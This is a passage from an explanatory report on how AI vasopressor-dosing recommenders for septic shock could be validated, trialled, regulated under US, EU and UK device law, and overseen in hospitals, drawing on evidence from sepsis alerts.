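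Trials of other intensive care software are scarce too. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, 2026) searched for randomised trials up to November 2025 and found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI. Eight of the ten reported an improvement in some aspect of care, such as how closely staff followed a protocol, but only two, both of warning systems, reported lower mortality.

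The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's registry entry, *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, describes a newer randomised trial of ChatGPT-5 as an adviser in critical illness, including sepsis and shock. Its results would provide little evidence about the AI Clinician or OVISS, because ChatGPT-5 is a general-purpose language model, not a dosing policy learned from sepsis records.

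The trial most similar to the missing one is PRECISE, in which a learned algorithm influences the type of fluid a patient receives, but not the amount. Doctors choose between normal saline and balanced crystalloids, which are closer in composition to blood plasma. Large trials have not found a consistent difference in mortality between them. *Global Collaboration Clarifies Sepsis Care for Children* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) reports that a pediatric trial with more than 9,000 patients in 47 emergency departments supports using either. PRECISE tests whether one group of adults nevertheless does better with balanced fluids.

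Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026), in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, explain how the algorithm finds this group. Earlier research had sorted patients with infections into four groups by temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The software calculates how far a new patient is from the centre of each group:

distance = Σ [(x − mean) / SD − c]²

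Here *x* is one of the patient's five measurements, the mean and standard deviation (SD) put it on a common scale, and *c* is the group's typical value on that scale. The patient joins the nearest group. Patients in group D have low blood pressure but a normal temperature, heart rate and breathing rate. In secondary analyses of earlier data, group D patients survived more often when given balanced fluids.

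When a doctor at one of six Emory hospitals in Georgia ordered saline for a patient in group D, the record system randomly assigned the patient to usual care or the intervention. For patients in the intervention group, the system showed the doctor a message that the patient might be more likely to survive with a balanced fluid and offered a replacement order. Doctors could keep the saline if they gave a reason. The system screened 361,522 emergency visits and randomised 2,012 patients. It showed the message 1,378 times, and doctors dismissed it 26.3% of the time.

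Emory University's *Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE)* is listed as completed, but its effect on patients does not appear to have been published. A good result would show that a learned rule can identify patients who benefit from a particular treatment. It would only weakly support a dosing program, because the PRECISE rule selects one of two standard fluids, while a dosing program makes a long series of decisions in which an extreme choice can kill.

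### What silent mode can reveal

PRECISE also illustrates the purpose of silent mode. Before the trial, Morrison and colleagues ran the algorithm silently on 25 randomly selected cases and calculated each patient's group separately as a check. In four cases, the record system had replaced a missing vital sign with a zero, and the algorithm classified the patient as if the zero were real.

A systolic blood pressure of zero is about five standard deviations below the average in the formula. A patient whose missing pressure was read as zero would therefore appear to be in profound shock and would tend to be placed in group D, the group with low blood pressure. The team added a rule to exclude patients with missing values and checked another 25 cases, all of which were correct. This check is evidence only against frequent errors, since software that misclassified 11% of patients would still have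 about a 5% chance of making no errors in 25 cases. The final version still accepts impossible numbers, such as a heart rate with an extra digit.

A dosing program depends on many more measurements, so it has more ways to fail like this. Silent mode lets a hospital check whether each measurement arrives, in the right units and soon enough to be useful. A program trained on past records may have learned from a lactate result recorded at the time the nurse drew the blood, although the doctor saw it an hour later. On live data, the program gets the result only after that delay. Staff can also count how often the program proposes an implausible dose or receives data from a patient unlike any in its training data.

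Such checks need more patients than the XP1 plan included. If a fault affects one patient in 100, it has only a 14% chance of affecting any of the first 15. A hospital would need about 300 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Silent mode cannot show whether patients would do better on the software's doses, because they get the doctor's. It also doesn't test the software's sequence of doses, since each new recommendation is for a patient already treated with the doctor's earlier doses. It doesn't show how doctors respond to the advice.

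### What hospitals have learned from sepsis alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model is an alert built into one of the most widely used hospital record systems in the United States. Researchers in Michigan tested it independently and found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the alert would flag 33 and miss 67, and it would also flag about 242 patients without sepsis. Papareddy and colleagues give a much worse figure, about 109 alerts for each true case. Both can be right if one counts patients and the other counts every alert, since one patient can set off many alerts.

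Many hospitals had adopted the model before this test. Epic overhauled it in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the Michigan figures do not describe current versions. With local training, each hospital also needs its own test, because a good result at one is weaker evidence about another. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review of 30 studies of sepsis prediction in real use, in which accuracy often fell after installation.

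A hospital that installed an equally poor dosing program might never notice, because no later diagnosis would expose it.

TREWS, an alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a better record. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that it ran for two years in five hospitals and correctly flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Staff evaluated nearly 90% of its alerts, an unusually high share. When they confirmed an alert within three hours, patients got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than when staff confirmed it later, dismissed it or never responded. Mortality was also 3.3 percentage points lower in the early-confirmation group.

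Hadweh and colleagues treat this study as rare prospective evidence that an alert can improve outcomes. The study followed patients as the hospitals treated them, but it did not assign them to groups at random, so it has the same weakness as the concordance analyses of treatment recommenders. A doctor is likely to confirm an alert quickly when the patient has a high fever and obvious pneumonia, and would probably have started antibiotics soon without it. When the signs are vague, the doctor takes longer, and the patient may do worse because the infection is harder to find. The researchers adjusted for severity and how patients presented, but records capture such differences imperfectly.

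Papareddy and colleagues point out that the study had no control group without TREWS. They also mention later criticism that it left out false detections and patients who had received antibiotics before the alert. Staff confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 11,000, but only about 8,000 of the alerts matched a case that researchers later identified as sepsis. The researchers' definition may have been too strict, or staff may have agreed with the alerts too readily.

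Studies of other alerts have found similar results. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths associated with COMPOSER, an alert at the University of California San Diego. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative fall in deaths associated with an alert in London hospitals, where flagged patients were also 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that the studies linking AI sepsis prediction with lower mortality were observational or compared periods before and after installation. Hospitals that install an alert often train staff and add response teams at the same time, and those changes could reduce deaths even without the software.

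A large enough randomised trial can separate the software's effect from the effects of such changes. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 trial, a language model reviewed the care of 180 patients and promptly told their emergency doctors how well they had followed a US sepsis protocol. The doctors of another 121 patients did not get this feedback. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the feedback improved compliance but had no significant effect on intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days. With only 301 patients, the trial could have missed even a large effect on deaths.

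Alerts can also do harm. Nguyen and colleagues list unnecessary antibiotics and fluids, interruptions, and attention diverted from other patients. Hospital rules can make these harms worse. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal described a cancer nurse in California who drew blood from a patient with leukaemia after a sepsis alert that she believed was false. She could override the alert only with a doctor's approval and feared discipline if she was wrong. A hospital that requires staff to justify each departure from a recommended dose could create the same pressure, even if its policy leaves the decision to the clinician.

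The most worrying result comes from a 2021 randomised trial by Wilson and colleagues, which tested an alert that told doctors when a patient had acute kidney injury, not sepsis. The alert had no benefit overall, and at the trial's two non-teaching hospitals more patients died with it than without it. The registry entry for an Imperial College London simulation study, *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, cites the trial as evidence that software can change doctors' behaviour in unexpected and harmful ways.

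The deaths at those two hospitals could be a chance finding, since analyzing each hospital separately will sometimes show a difference that isn't real. Nobody has established how the alert could have caused them. But the alert only gave doctors correct information about their patients, which most people would have assumed was harmless. A program that recommends doses has more obvious ways to hurt people, and the kidney trial suggests that the program's effect could differ between hospitals.

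### From silent running to a randomised trial

A sensible path to clinical use has three stages. The first is a silent run on a few hundred patients at each hospital. The team should decide beforehand what counts as passing, for example that no recommendation exceeds a hard limit and that the software always withholds advice when a vital measurement is missing. If the software fails, the team corrects it and repeats the silent run, as the PRECISE team did.

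The next step is a small, closely supervised study in which doctors see the system's advice while treating patients. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers this stage for AI-based decision support. Researchers who follow it should describe how clinicians used the system, how often they followed its advice, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the software during the study. Readers need these details to tell whether a disappointing result came from bad advice, poor presentation of the advice or doctors ignoring it.

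XP2 fits this stage. A supervised study like this can justify a trial but cannot replace one. Even if all 64 participants were patients, a fault that harmed one patient in 100 would have a slightly better than even chance of going undetected. The study's doctors are also experienced, so good results would not show that the software is safe for a junior doctor alone at night.

The third stage is the randomised trial that Martin-Loeches and Zhang call for, which measures patient outcomes. Even a poor recommendation may prompt a doctor to reassess the patient, so doctors treating the control group could be given a screen that displays the patient's measurements and asks for a reassessment, but does not recommend a dose. If the recommender did no better than this reminder, hospitals could use the reminder alone.

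### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 30% of patients die under usual care and the recommender lowers this to 27%. That is a relative reduction of 10%, the figure that the AI Clinician's developers give in the XP1 registry entry, and it is far more modest than the halving of deaths (or better) that their off-policy estimates implied. The usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is

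n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two mortality rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% *power*, meaning that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1971) / 0.0009, or about 3,550 patients per arm and 7,100 in total.

The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

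| Mortality under usual care | Mortality with the recommender | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 860 |
| 30% | 27% | 3,550 |
| 30% | 28.5% | 14,400 |
| 15% | 13.5% | 8,500 |

The last row uses the same 10% relative reduction, but with mortality close to that seen in CLOVERS, the trial that compared restrictive and liberal use of fluids. Enrolling only very sick patients would allow a smaller trial, but the result might not apply to patients who are less sick.

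These figures assume that doctors' decisions about whether to follow the advice do not reduce the 3-point benefit. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors stopped 29% of safe recommendations. If a trial lost 29% of the benefit as a result, mortality would fall by 2.1 points instead of 3, and the trial would need twice as many patients, about 7,100 per arm. Analysing only the patients whose doctors followed the advice would bring back the confounding that randomisation removes. PRECISE avoids this by comparing everyone as randomised, whatever fluid they received.

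Seven thousand patients is a lot, but other trials have enrolled as many, and the children's fluid trial enrolled more than 9,000. Morrison and colleagues argue that building a trial into the record system makes it much cheaper, since the software finds the patients, randomises them and delivers the recommendation. They list the timing of vasopressors among the decisions that could be tested this way. They acknowledge that their record system could run the PRECISE algorithm only because it reduces to a few simple sums, which may not be true of more complex models.

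### Patients, doctors or hospitals

A trial needs the fewest participants when it randomises individual patients. The ARISE FLUIDS trial, whose protocol is *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, randomises patients separately at each site, so every hospital treats patients in both arms. It compares early vasopressors with a larger volume of fluid, and doctors must know which treatment they are giving. The researchers therefore hide each assignment until the patient has entered the trial and use an outcome that doctors' opinions cannot influence. A trial of a recommender would need both precautions.

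Doctors may learn from a recommender during a trial. A doctor who sees it recommend earlier vasopressors for ten patients may start treating the eleventh the same way, even if that patient is in the control group. This makes the two arms more alike, so the trial underestimates the software's effect.

Randomising whole hospitals or intensive care units avoids most of this, but it needs many more patients, because patients in one unit share its staff and habits. The number is multiplied by the *design effect*:

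design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per unit, and ρ (rho) measures how similar outcomes are within a unit. It is 0 when outcomes in the same unit are no more alike than outcomes in different units, and 1 when they are identical. With 200 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 2.99. Each arm would then need about 10,600 patients in 54 units, instead of 3,550 patients. Adding patients at the same units would help much less than adding units.

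One compromise is to randomise doctors, as the feedback trial did with its 66. This works when one doctor is mainly responsible for a patient, but poorly in intensive care, where shifts change and teams decide together. Another is for hospitals to alternate between periods with and without the software, as they alternated between vasopressin thresholds in the VASSPR trial. Each hospital is then compared with itself, which reduces the number of patients needed. But doctors may remember what they learned from the software after it is switched off, so the order of the periods should be random, and researchers may need to exclude data from the first weeks after each switch.

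Whichever design they choose, researchers should plan in advance to compare the effect across hospitals, including small and non-teaching ones. The harm in the kidney trial might have gone unnoticed if all its hospitals had been large university centres.

### Consent and stopping early

Patients with septic shock are often too ill to consent, and treatment cannot wait while researchers look for a relative. Researchers in PRECISE were allowed to enrol patients without consent because the risk was minimal and asking was impracticable. That argument is reasonable for a choice between two fluids that doctors already use interchangeably, but much weaker for a program that might recommend a vasopressor dose few doctors would give. Limiting the software to doses doctors normally give would strengthen the case for a waiver but would limit how much the software could improve on usual practice. Alternatively,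 researchers can enrol patients in an emergency and ask them or their families afterwards for permission to continue.

When a trial randomises whole hospitals, patients can refuse the use of their data but cannot easily choose a hospital without the software. Doctors are also participants, since the trial studies their decisions, and XP2 allows them to decline to take part.

An independent monitoring board should review the results during the trial and be able to stop it. If the board tested for a difference five times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false positive would rise to about 14%. Boards therefore require much stronger evidence to stop a trial early for benefit. Many will stop for harm on weaker evidence, because patients may die if a harmful treatment continues and little is lost if a useless one is stopped.

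Death counts alone would warn the board slowly. After the first 1,000 patients, the uncertainty in the difference in death rates between arms would be nearly 6 percentage points in either direction, so a recommender that caused three extra deaths per 100 patients could easily look harmless. The board should also see counts of sudden dose changes, extreme recommendations that doctors accepted and failures in the data feed. Some of these events should lead to the software being suspended at once, without a statistical test. For example, if PRECISE's zeros had reached a dosing program during a trial, one confirmed case would have been enough reason to switch the program off.

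Developers will want to correct such faults and improve the software during the trial. Each change slightly alters the treatment, and Munoz and colleagues found that trial reports often omitted which version of an algorithm was tested. Repairing a data feed need not invalidate the earlier results, but a retrained policy that recommends different doses is a new intervention, and results from patients treated under the old policy cannot count as evidence for it.

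## Approval, hospital oversight and monitoring

Suppose a company builds a program that reads an intensive care patient's record every hour and recommends a norepinephrine dose to the doctor. The United States, the European Union and Great Britain would almost certainly all regulate it as a medical device, but their requirements differ, and the European and British rules are still changing. Approval only allows the company to sell the program. A hospital that buys it still has to check that it works on local patients and decide who can switch it off.

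### The four conditions in US law

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and software must meet all four of its conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets them. The statute is binding, while the guidance only sets out the agency's current thinking. This is how the conditions would probably apply to the vasopressor program:

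| Condition for exemption | FDA's interpretation | Vasopressor program |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, test signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | Repeated measurements count as a pattern | Probably fails, because it uses hourly vital signs |
| Displays or analyses medical information | A single meaningful result, such as one potassium level, qualifies | Lactate results qualify, but hourly vital signs probably do not |
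| Supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | Options qualify, but a specific treatment directive does not | Fails if it gives one dose |
| Lets the professional independently review the basis of the advice | Urgent decisions leave too little time for this | Fails |

The first condition depends on how often the program takes measurements. In one FDA example, software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings fails this condition. In another, software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily readings meets it and fails only the third and fourth. The AI Clinician's four-hour steps fall between hourly and daily readings, and the FDA acknowledges a continuum.

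A developer could meet the third condition by showing several acceptable doses, which Gottesman and colleagues recommended for other reasons. The FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions. This policy is unlikely to cover vasopressor recommendations, since several doses are often reasonable for the same patient.

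The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because septic shock requires urgent decisions, however the screen is designed. The FDA reasons that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA supports its concern with a single aerospace conference paper from 2004. The criticism of the evidence is fair. The experiments with doctors described earlier provide better evidence of automation bias, but they did not put doctors under real time pressure, so they cannot show that urgency makes it worse. The FDA's conclusion does not depend on urgency worsening the bias, because a doctor with two minutes to choose a dose cannot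 review how a program learned from thousands of patients.

The AI Clinician might fail the fourth condition even if treatment decisions were not urgent. The FDA recommends giving doctors a plain-language description of the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, along with a warning when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA classifies it as a device, partly because doctors cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation. The AI Clinician's explanations similarly did not show why the recommended dose was right.

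Other FDA examples are even closer to the vasopressor program. The agency treats a sepsis alarm as a device, along with software that uses a stroke patient's scan report to advise whether to start a particular drug. But software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry to suggest several intravenous fluids can be exempt. A fluid recommender for septic shock could not rely on that example, because the decision it supports is urgent.

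The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for a program that advises on urgent vasopressor doses.

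### US authorisation and later changes

The closest US precedent is Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, a diagnostic aid that the FDA authorised in April 2024. It estimates the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours, but does not recommend treatment. The FDA used its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. A company with a similar diagnostic aid can now try to show that its product is substantially equivalent to the ImmunoScore, which is usually quicker than the De Novo route.

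The vasopressor program could not easily use that shortcut, because it has a different purpose and its mistakes would harm patients in a different way. It would probably need its own De Novo authorisation or premarket approval, the more demanding route for high-risk devices. No learned vasopressor recommender appears to have either.

Section 515C of the same Act lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make once the program is on sale, how the company will test them and what risks they carry. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

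Suppose the company wants to retrain the program every year on newer records. Its plan could require that the new version's dose stay within 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute of the old version's in 95% of test cases. The new version would also have to stay within every hard limit and pass a silent run on live data. These tests can show that the two versions behave alike, but not that patients would do as well on the new version's doses where the two differ, because estimates from old records are too unreliable.

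Such plans therefore suit repairs and small adjustments. A version that recommends substantially different doses or extends the program from intensive care to the emergency department should need new clinical evidence.

### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts decision-support software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under its Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

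A wrong vasopressor dose can kill, so the wording of the EU's medical device rules suggests class III. The manufacturer might argue for class IIb, since under EU guidance the class also depends on how far the software determines the treatment rather than leaving the decision to a doctor. In either class, the product must be assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that certifies devices. Because this assessment is required, the program is also a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act.

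The AI Act also requires the company to manage risks throughout the product's life and to test the program against measures and thresholds set in advance. That would rule out a requirement with no numerical limit, like the one Jia and colleagues set for sudden dose changes. The program must log events automatically, and its design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it.

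Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the instructions for use, and monitor the program. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the program is dangerous, they must suspend its use and tell the company.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets these dates:

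| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Companies and hospitals must support staff in learning about AI, but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already gives equal protection |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
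| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Until August 2028, the Medical Device Regulation provides most of the protection. After that, the notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so the company will not need a separate certificate. The Commission can limit many of the company's duties where they duplicate device law, but it cannot limit the article on hospitals' duties.

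The transition rules could discourage improvements. If the company puts the program on the market before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties unless it significantly changes the design. Retraining could count as a significant change, so the company might keep an outdated policy in use to avoid the extra work. The 2030 deadline would limit this if the program was intended for public hospitals and those hospitals count as public authorities.

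Under the AI Act, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the company specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. This rule resembles the American change plan and has the same weakness when the new version recommends different doses.

A further proposal, made by the Commission in December 2025, would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where only a few of its articles apply directly. The German Medical Association (2026) wants lawmakers either to drop this change or to write the Act's high-risk requirements and hospitals' duties into device law. It warns that patients would otherwise be less safe.

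According to MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, the European Parliament supported a single route through device law, but the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed in the July amendment. The group now sees the revision of device law as the main opportunity to change this. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026) indicates that in June national governments still had work to do before agreeing on a position. The proposed revision does not appear to have become law since.

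Raszke, Giebel and colleagues (2025), in *User-Oriented Requirements for Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Sepsis*, found no AI decision support for sepsis in Germany's standard insured care, only a few prototypes. They cite legal hurdles but also a shortage of prospective studies, which a simpler approval process would not fix.

### British device rules and the NHS safety standards

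In Great Britain, the company must register the program with the MHRA, show that it meets the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and report serious incidents after sale. The classification rules come from an older EU directive, which let companies put much decision-support software in the lowest class and certify it themselves. The MHRA has planned to move such software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts the EU's CE mark, so a company that has passed the European assessment can sell the same product in Britain.

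The NHS in England has two further safety standards for health software: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for hospitals and other organisations that use the software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the documents that one of its assessments requires from suppliers: a risk management plan, a safety case report and a log that tracks each hazard from discovery to monitoring.

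The hospital has to assess the risks of its own installation and check that the manufacturer has met DCB0129. This division of work suits a vasopressor program because most of the causes of sudden dose changes that Jia and colleagues identified, such as failed pumps, lie outside the model, and a manufacturer cannot control them remotely.

The standards also cover updates. The minister for patient safety wrote in a 2024 letter, reported in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, that risk management must continue throughout a technology's life, including version upgrades. The hospital should therefore reassess the risks whenever the company installs a new version, even if the regulator has already accepted the change.

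NHS England describes the legal force of these standards inconsistently. Its *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. But NHS England's review says health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, meaning they must take them seriously but are not strictly bound by them. Legal changes in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on software suppliers. The difference may be small in practice, because NHS England also tells hospitals not to adopt technology that does not meet the standards.

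The current versions of these requirements date from 2018. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, health organisations and safety experts. All the groups supported keeping the requirements mandatory, and all identified gaps, including AI governance. They also wanted closer monitoring after installation and clearer consequences for organisations that do not comply. A public consultation closed in September 2026, but replacements do not seem to have appeared yet.

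### What a hospital has to arrange

American hospitals rely more on professional guidance. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance in September 2025 on local oversight, risk assessment, monitoring, staff training and the voluntary reporting of safety events. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has also published guidance on how organisations should use and govern clinical AI. In October 2026 the association added a framework on who should be responsible for failures.

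The table applies these laws and standards to the vasopressor program. "Proposal" means a step that the evidence supports but no rule clearly requires.

| Arrangement | Failure it guards against | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named clinical owner | Staff notice a fault, but nobody is responsible for acting on it | NHS standard; EU law from August 2028; professional guidance in the US |
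| Local validation | Data are missing or mislabelled, or patients differ from those in the training records | NHS standard for local risk assessment; professional guidance in the US; a silent run is a proposal |
| Defined patients and exclusions | Doctors get advice for patients on whom nobody has tested the program | Law requires the company to state the intended use; further local exclusions are a proposal |
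| Authority to override and switch off | Staff follow bad advice for fear of discipline, or a fault continues overnight | EU law from August 2028; otherwise a proposal |
| Records of advice and response | Investigators cannot tell bad advice from good advice that staff ignored | EU law from August 2028 for automatic logs; recording the doctor's response is a proposal |
| Monitoring | Patients, practice or the software change after installation | NHS standard; EU law from August 2028; professional guidance in the US |
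| Incident reporting | Other hospitals repeat the same accident | Law for manufacturers in all three places and for hospitals in the US |
| Downtime plan | Staff use outdated advice or struggle to choose a dose unaided | Part of the NHS risk assessment; otherwise a proposal |

The clinical owner should be a senior intensive care doctor with time set aside for the work and the authority to suspend the program. A committee can advise, but it cannot respond quickly to a fault overnight. The nurse in charge of each shift should also be able to switch the program off without first reaching the owner, because suspending it by mistake only returns the unit to its usual way of working, while leaving a faulty program running until morning could harm several patients.

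**Local validation.** Sepsis alerts show why each hospital needs to do its own tests. A common measure of an alert's accuracy is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the alert scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Papareddy and colleagues report that the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUC of about 0.63 in the Michigan test. TREWS had an AUC of 0.97 in its developers' internal data and 0.88 in prospective use.

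A dosing program has no comparable score, because nobody knows the right dose for each patient. The hospital can still check how the program behaves during a silent run and repeat Ren and Liao's audit on copies of local records. If the program fails either test, the hospital should not use it to guide treatment.

**Patients and exclusions.** An intensive care unit might exclude some patients who fall within the company's stated intended use, such as those receiving comfort care, those whose doctors are deliberately keeping blood pressure high after a brain bleed, and those on a vasopressor that the program does not recognise. Software often cannot identify these patients from their measurements, so the hospital could leave the program off by default and have a doctor switch it on for each patient after checking a short list of exclusions. The doctor should repeat the check when the aims of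 treatment change.

**Records.** An automatic log may show only what the program did. To investigate a bad outcome, the hospital also needs to know what the doctor and nurse did. For each recommendation, the record should include:

- the software version and the measurements as the program received them
- the recommended dose, with any warning or limit that the program applied
- the dose that the doctor ordered and the dose that the pump delivered
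- the time of each step

These records let investigators tell which of several possible causes led to an accident. If the program received a blood pressure of zero, the fault was in the data feed. If it received the correct pressure and still recommended a dangerous dose, the fault was in the policy. If the recommendation was sensible but the pump delivered ten times the recommended dose, investigators should look at the order and the equipment.

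Doctors' reasons for rejecting advice are also useful, but a long form would make rejection harder than acceptance. A short optional list of choices, such as "bedside examination" or "wrong data", would be better. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for some purposes. A hospital that wants to compare a full year of patients and follow each for 90 days must keep its records for at least 15 months.

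### Noticing that something has changed

A program can become outdated even if nobody changes it. For example, the 2026 guideline lowered the blood pressure target for older patients, so a program trained on earlier records may keep recommending doses that suit the old target. The clinical owner should review the program whenever a relevant guideline changes, without waiting for the statistics to show a problem.

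The share of recommendations that doctors accept is easy to track but hard to interpret. Suppose doctors usually accept 70%, and the program makes 400 recommendations a week. If every decision were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) = 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. A common rule is to investigate when a result is more than three standard errors from its usual level, which here means below 63% or above 77%.

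But hourly recommendations for the same patient are not independent. The 400 might come from 17 patients, with about 24 recommendations each. If decisions about the same patient have a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.1, or 3.3, which raises the standard error to about 4.2 points and widens the limits to roughly 57% and 83%. A hospital that used the narrower limits would often investigate random variation, and staff might start ignoring the warnings.

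If the share of recommendations that doctors accept rises to 90%, the advice may have improved, or doctors may have stopped checking it. The hospital can find out which by occasionally asking doctors to enter their own dose before they see the program's. If the two doses still differ but doctors nearly always switch to the program's, the owner should ask senior doctors to review a sample of those cases.

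Frequent acceptance also complicates retraining, because the program's advice shapes the treatment in new records. A later version trained on those records would learn partly from doses the earlier version recommended, and would have fewer examples of the alternatives. The company should mark which doses followed a recommendation. This would not remove the problem, but without the marks nobody could tell how large it was.

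### Incidents, downtime and withdrawal

When a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death, US hospitals must report it to the FDA and, if known, to the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. It is hard to recognise when this program may have contributed, because many patients with septic shock die despite good care. Staff may attribute a death to the infection and never look at the recommended doses.

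The hospital should check for faults in the recommender before anyone suspects one. For example, it could automatically review every case in which a doctor accepted a large dose change and the patient's blood pressure then moved sharply in the wrong direction. Staff should also report dangerous recommendations that a doctor stopped in time, because the next doctor might not notice the same fault. Reporting rules often do not cover these near misses.

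Hospitals should prepare for downtime with more than a notice that the program is unavailable. Norepinephrine acts within minutes, but a frozen screen could show the same dose for hours. This is more dangerous than a blank screen because the old recommendation looks current. Each recommendation should show when the program made it and disappear after a fixed period, or as soon as an essential measurement stops arriving. Staff should also regularly treat patients without the program to maintain the skills they need during an outage.

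The hospital should decide before installation what would make it suspend the program. A single recommendation based on another patient's data, a dose above a hard limit, or an update that nobody approved should each be enough. Before restarting the program, the owner should know the cause, confirm the repair on past cases and repeat a short silent run.

A hospital is justified in withdrawing the program permanently if, for example, the company stops supporting it, a trial shows that it does not help patients, or staff reject so much of its advice that it only adds work. The hospital should keep the logs and the final software version, because an investigation into a patient's death may begin long after the withdrawal.

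## Moral responsibility when a doctor follows the software

When a patient dies after a doctor accepts a bad recommendation, who is morally responsible and who is legally liable are separate questions. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake that its managers could not have prevented. A doctor who accepts a dangerous dose without looking at the patient has acted badly even if the patient recovers and nobody can sue. Habli and colleagues, who used the AI Clinician as their example, deliberately did not address the law.

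### Control and understanding

Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for an action only if they meet two conditions, which go back to Aristotle. The *control condition* requires that they had control over the decision, unless they lost it through recklessness. The *epistemic condition* requires that they understood the decision and its likely consequences well enough, unless their ignorance was due to negligence. For example, a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial does not meet the epistemic condition and is not to blame, but would be if the label had been correct and the nurse had not read it.

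Doctors who use the AI Clinician still choose the dose, and Habli and colleagues accept that these doctors meet both conditions for moral responsibility for that final choice. But they have handed the earlier step of interpreting the data to the software. Without it, a doctor looks at the blood pressure, the lactate and the fluid given so far, decides what matters most and chooses a dose.

Doctors have less control when a program weighs a patient's measurements to recommend a dose, because they cannot change how it weighs them or be sure that it does so as they would want. The developers could not fully specify the right weighting in advance either, since treatments, diagnoses and infections keep changing. Doctors also understand the decision less well, because they cannot tell how the program reached its dose and have no agreed best practice to compare it with.

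Letting doctors inspect the program would be of limited help. They could read the AI Clinician's finished policy, which is a table of 750 states and doses, but it wouldn't show them why a dose is good for patients in a given state. The justification for each dose depends on values calculated from thousands of old records, which are subject to confounding.

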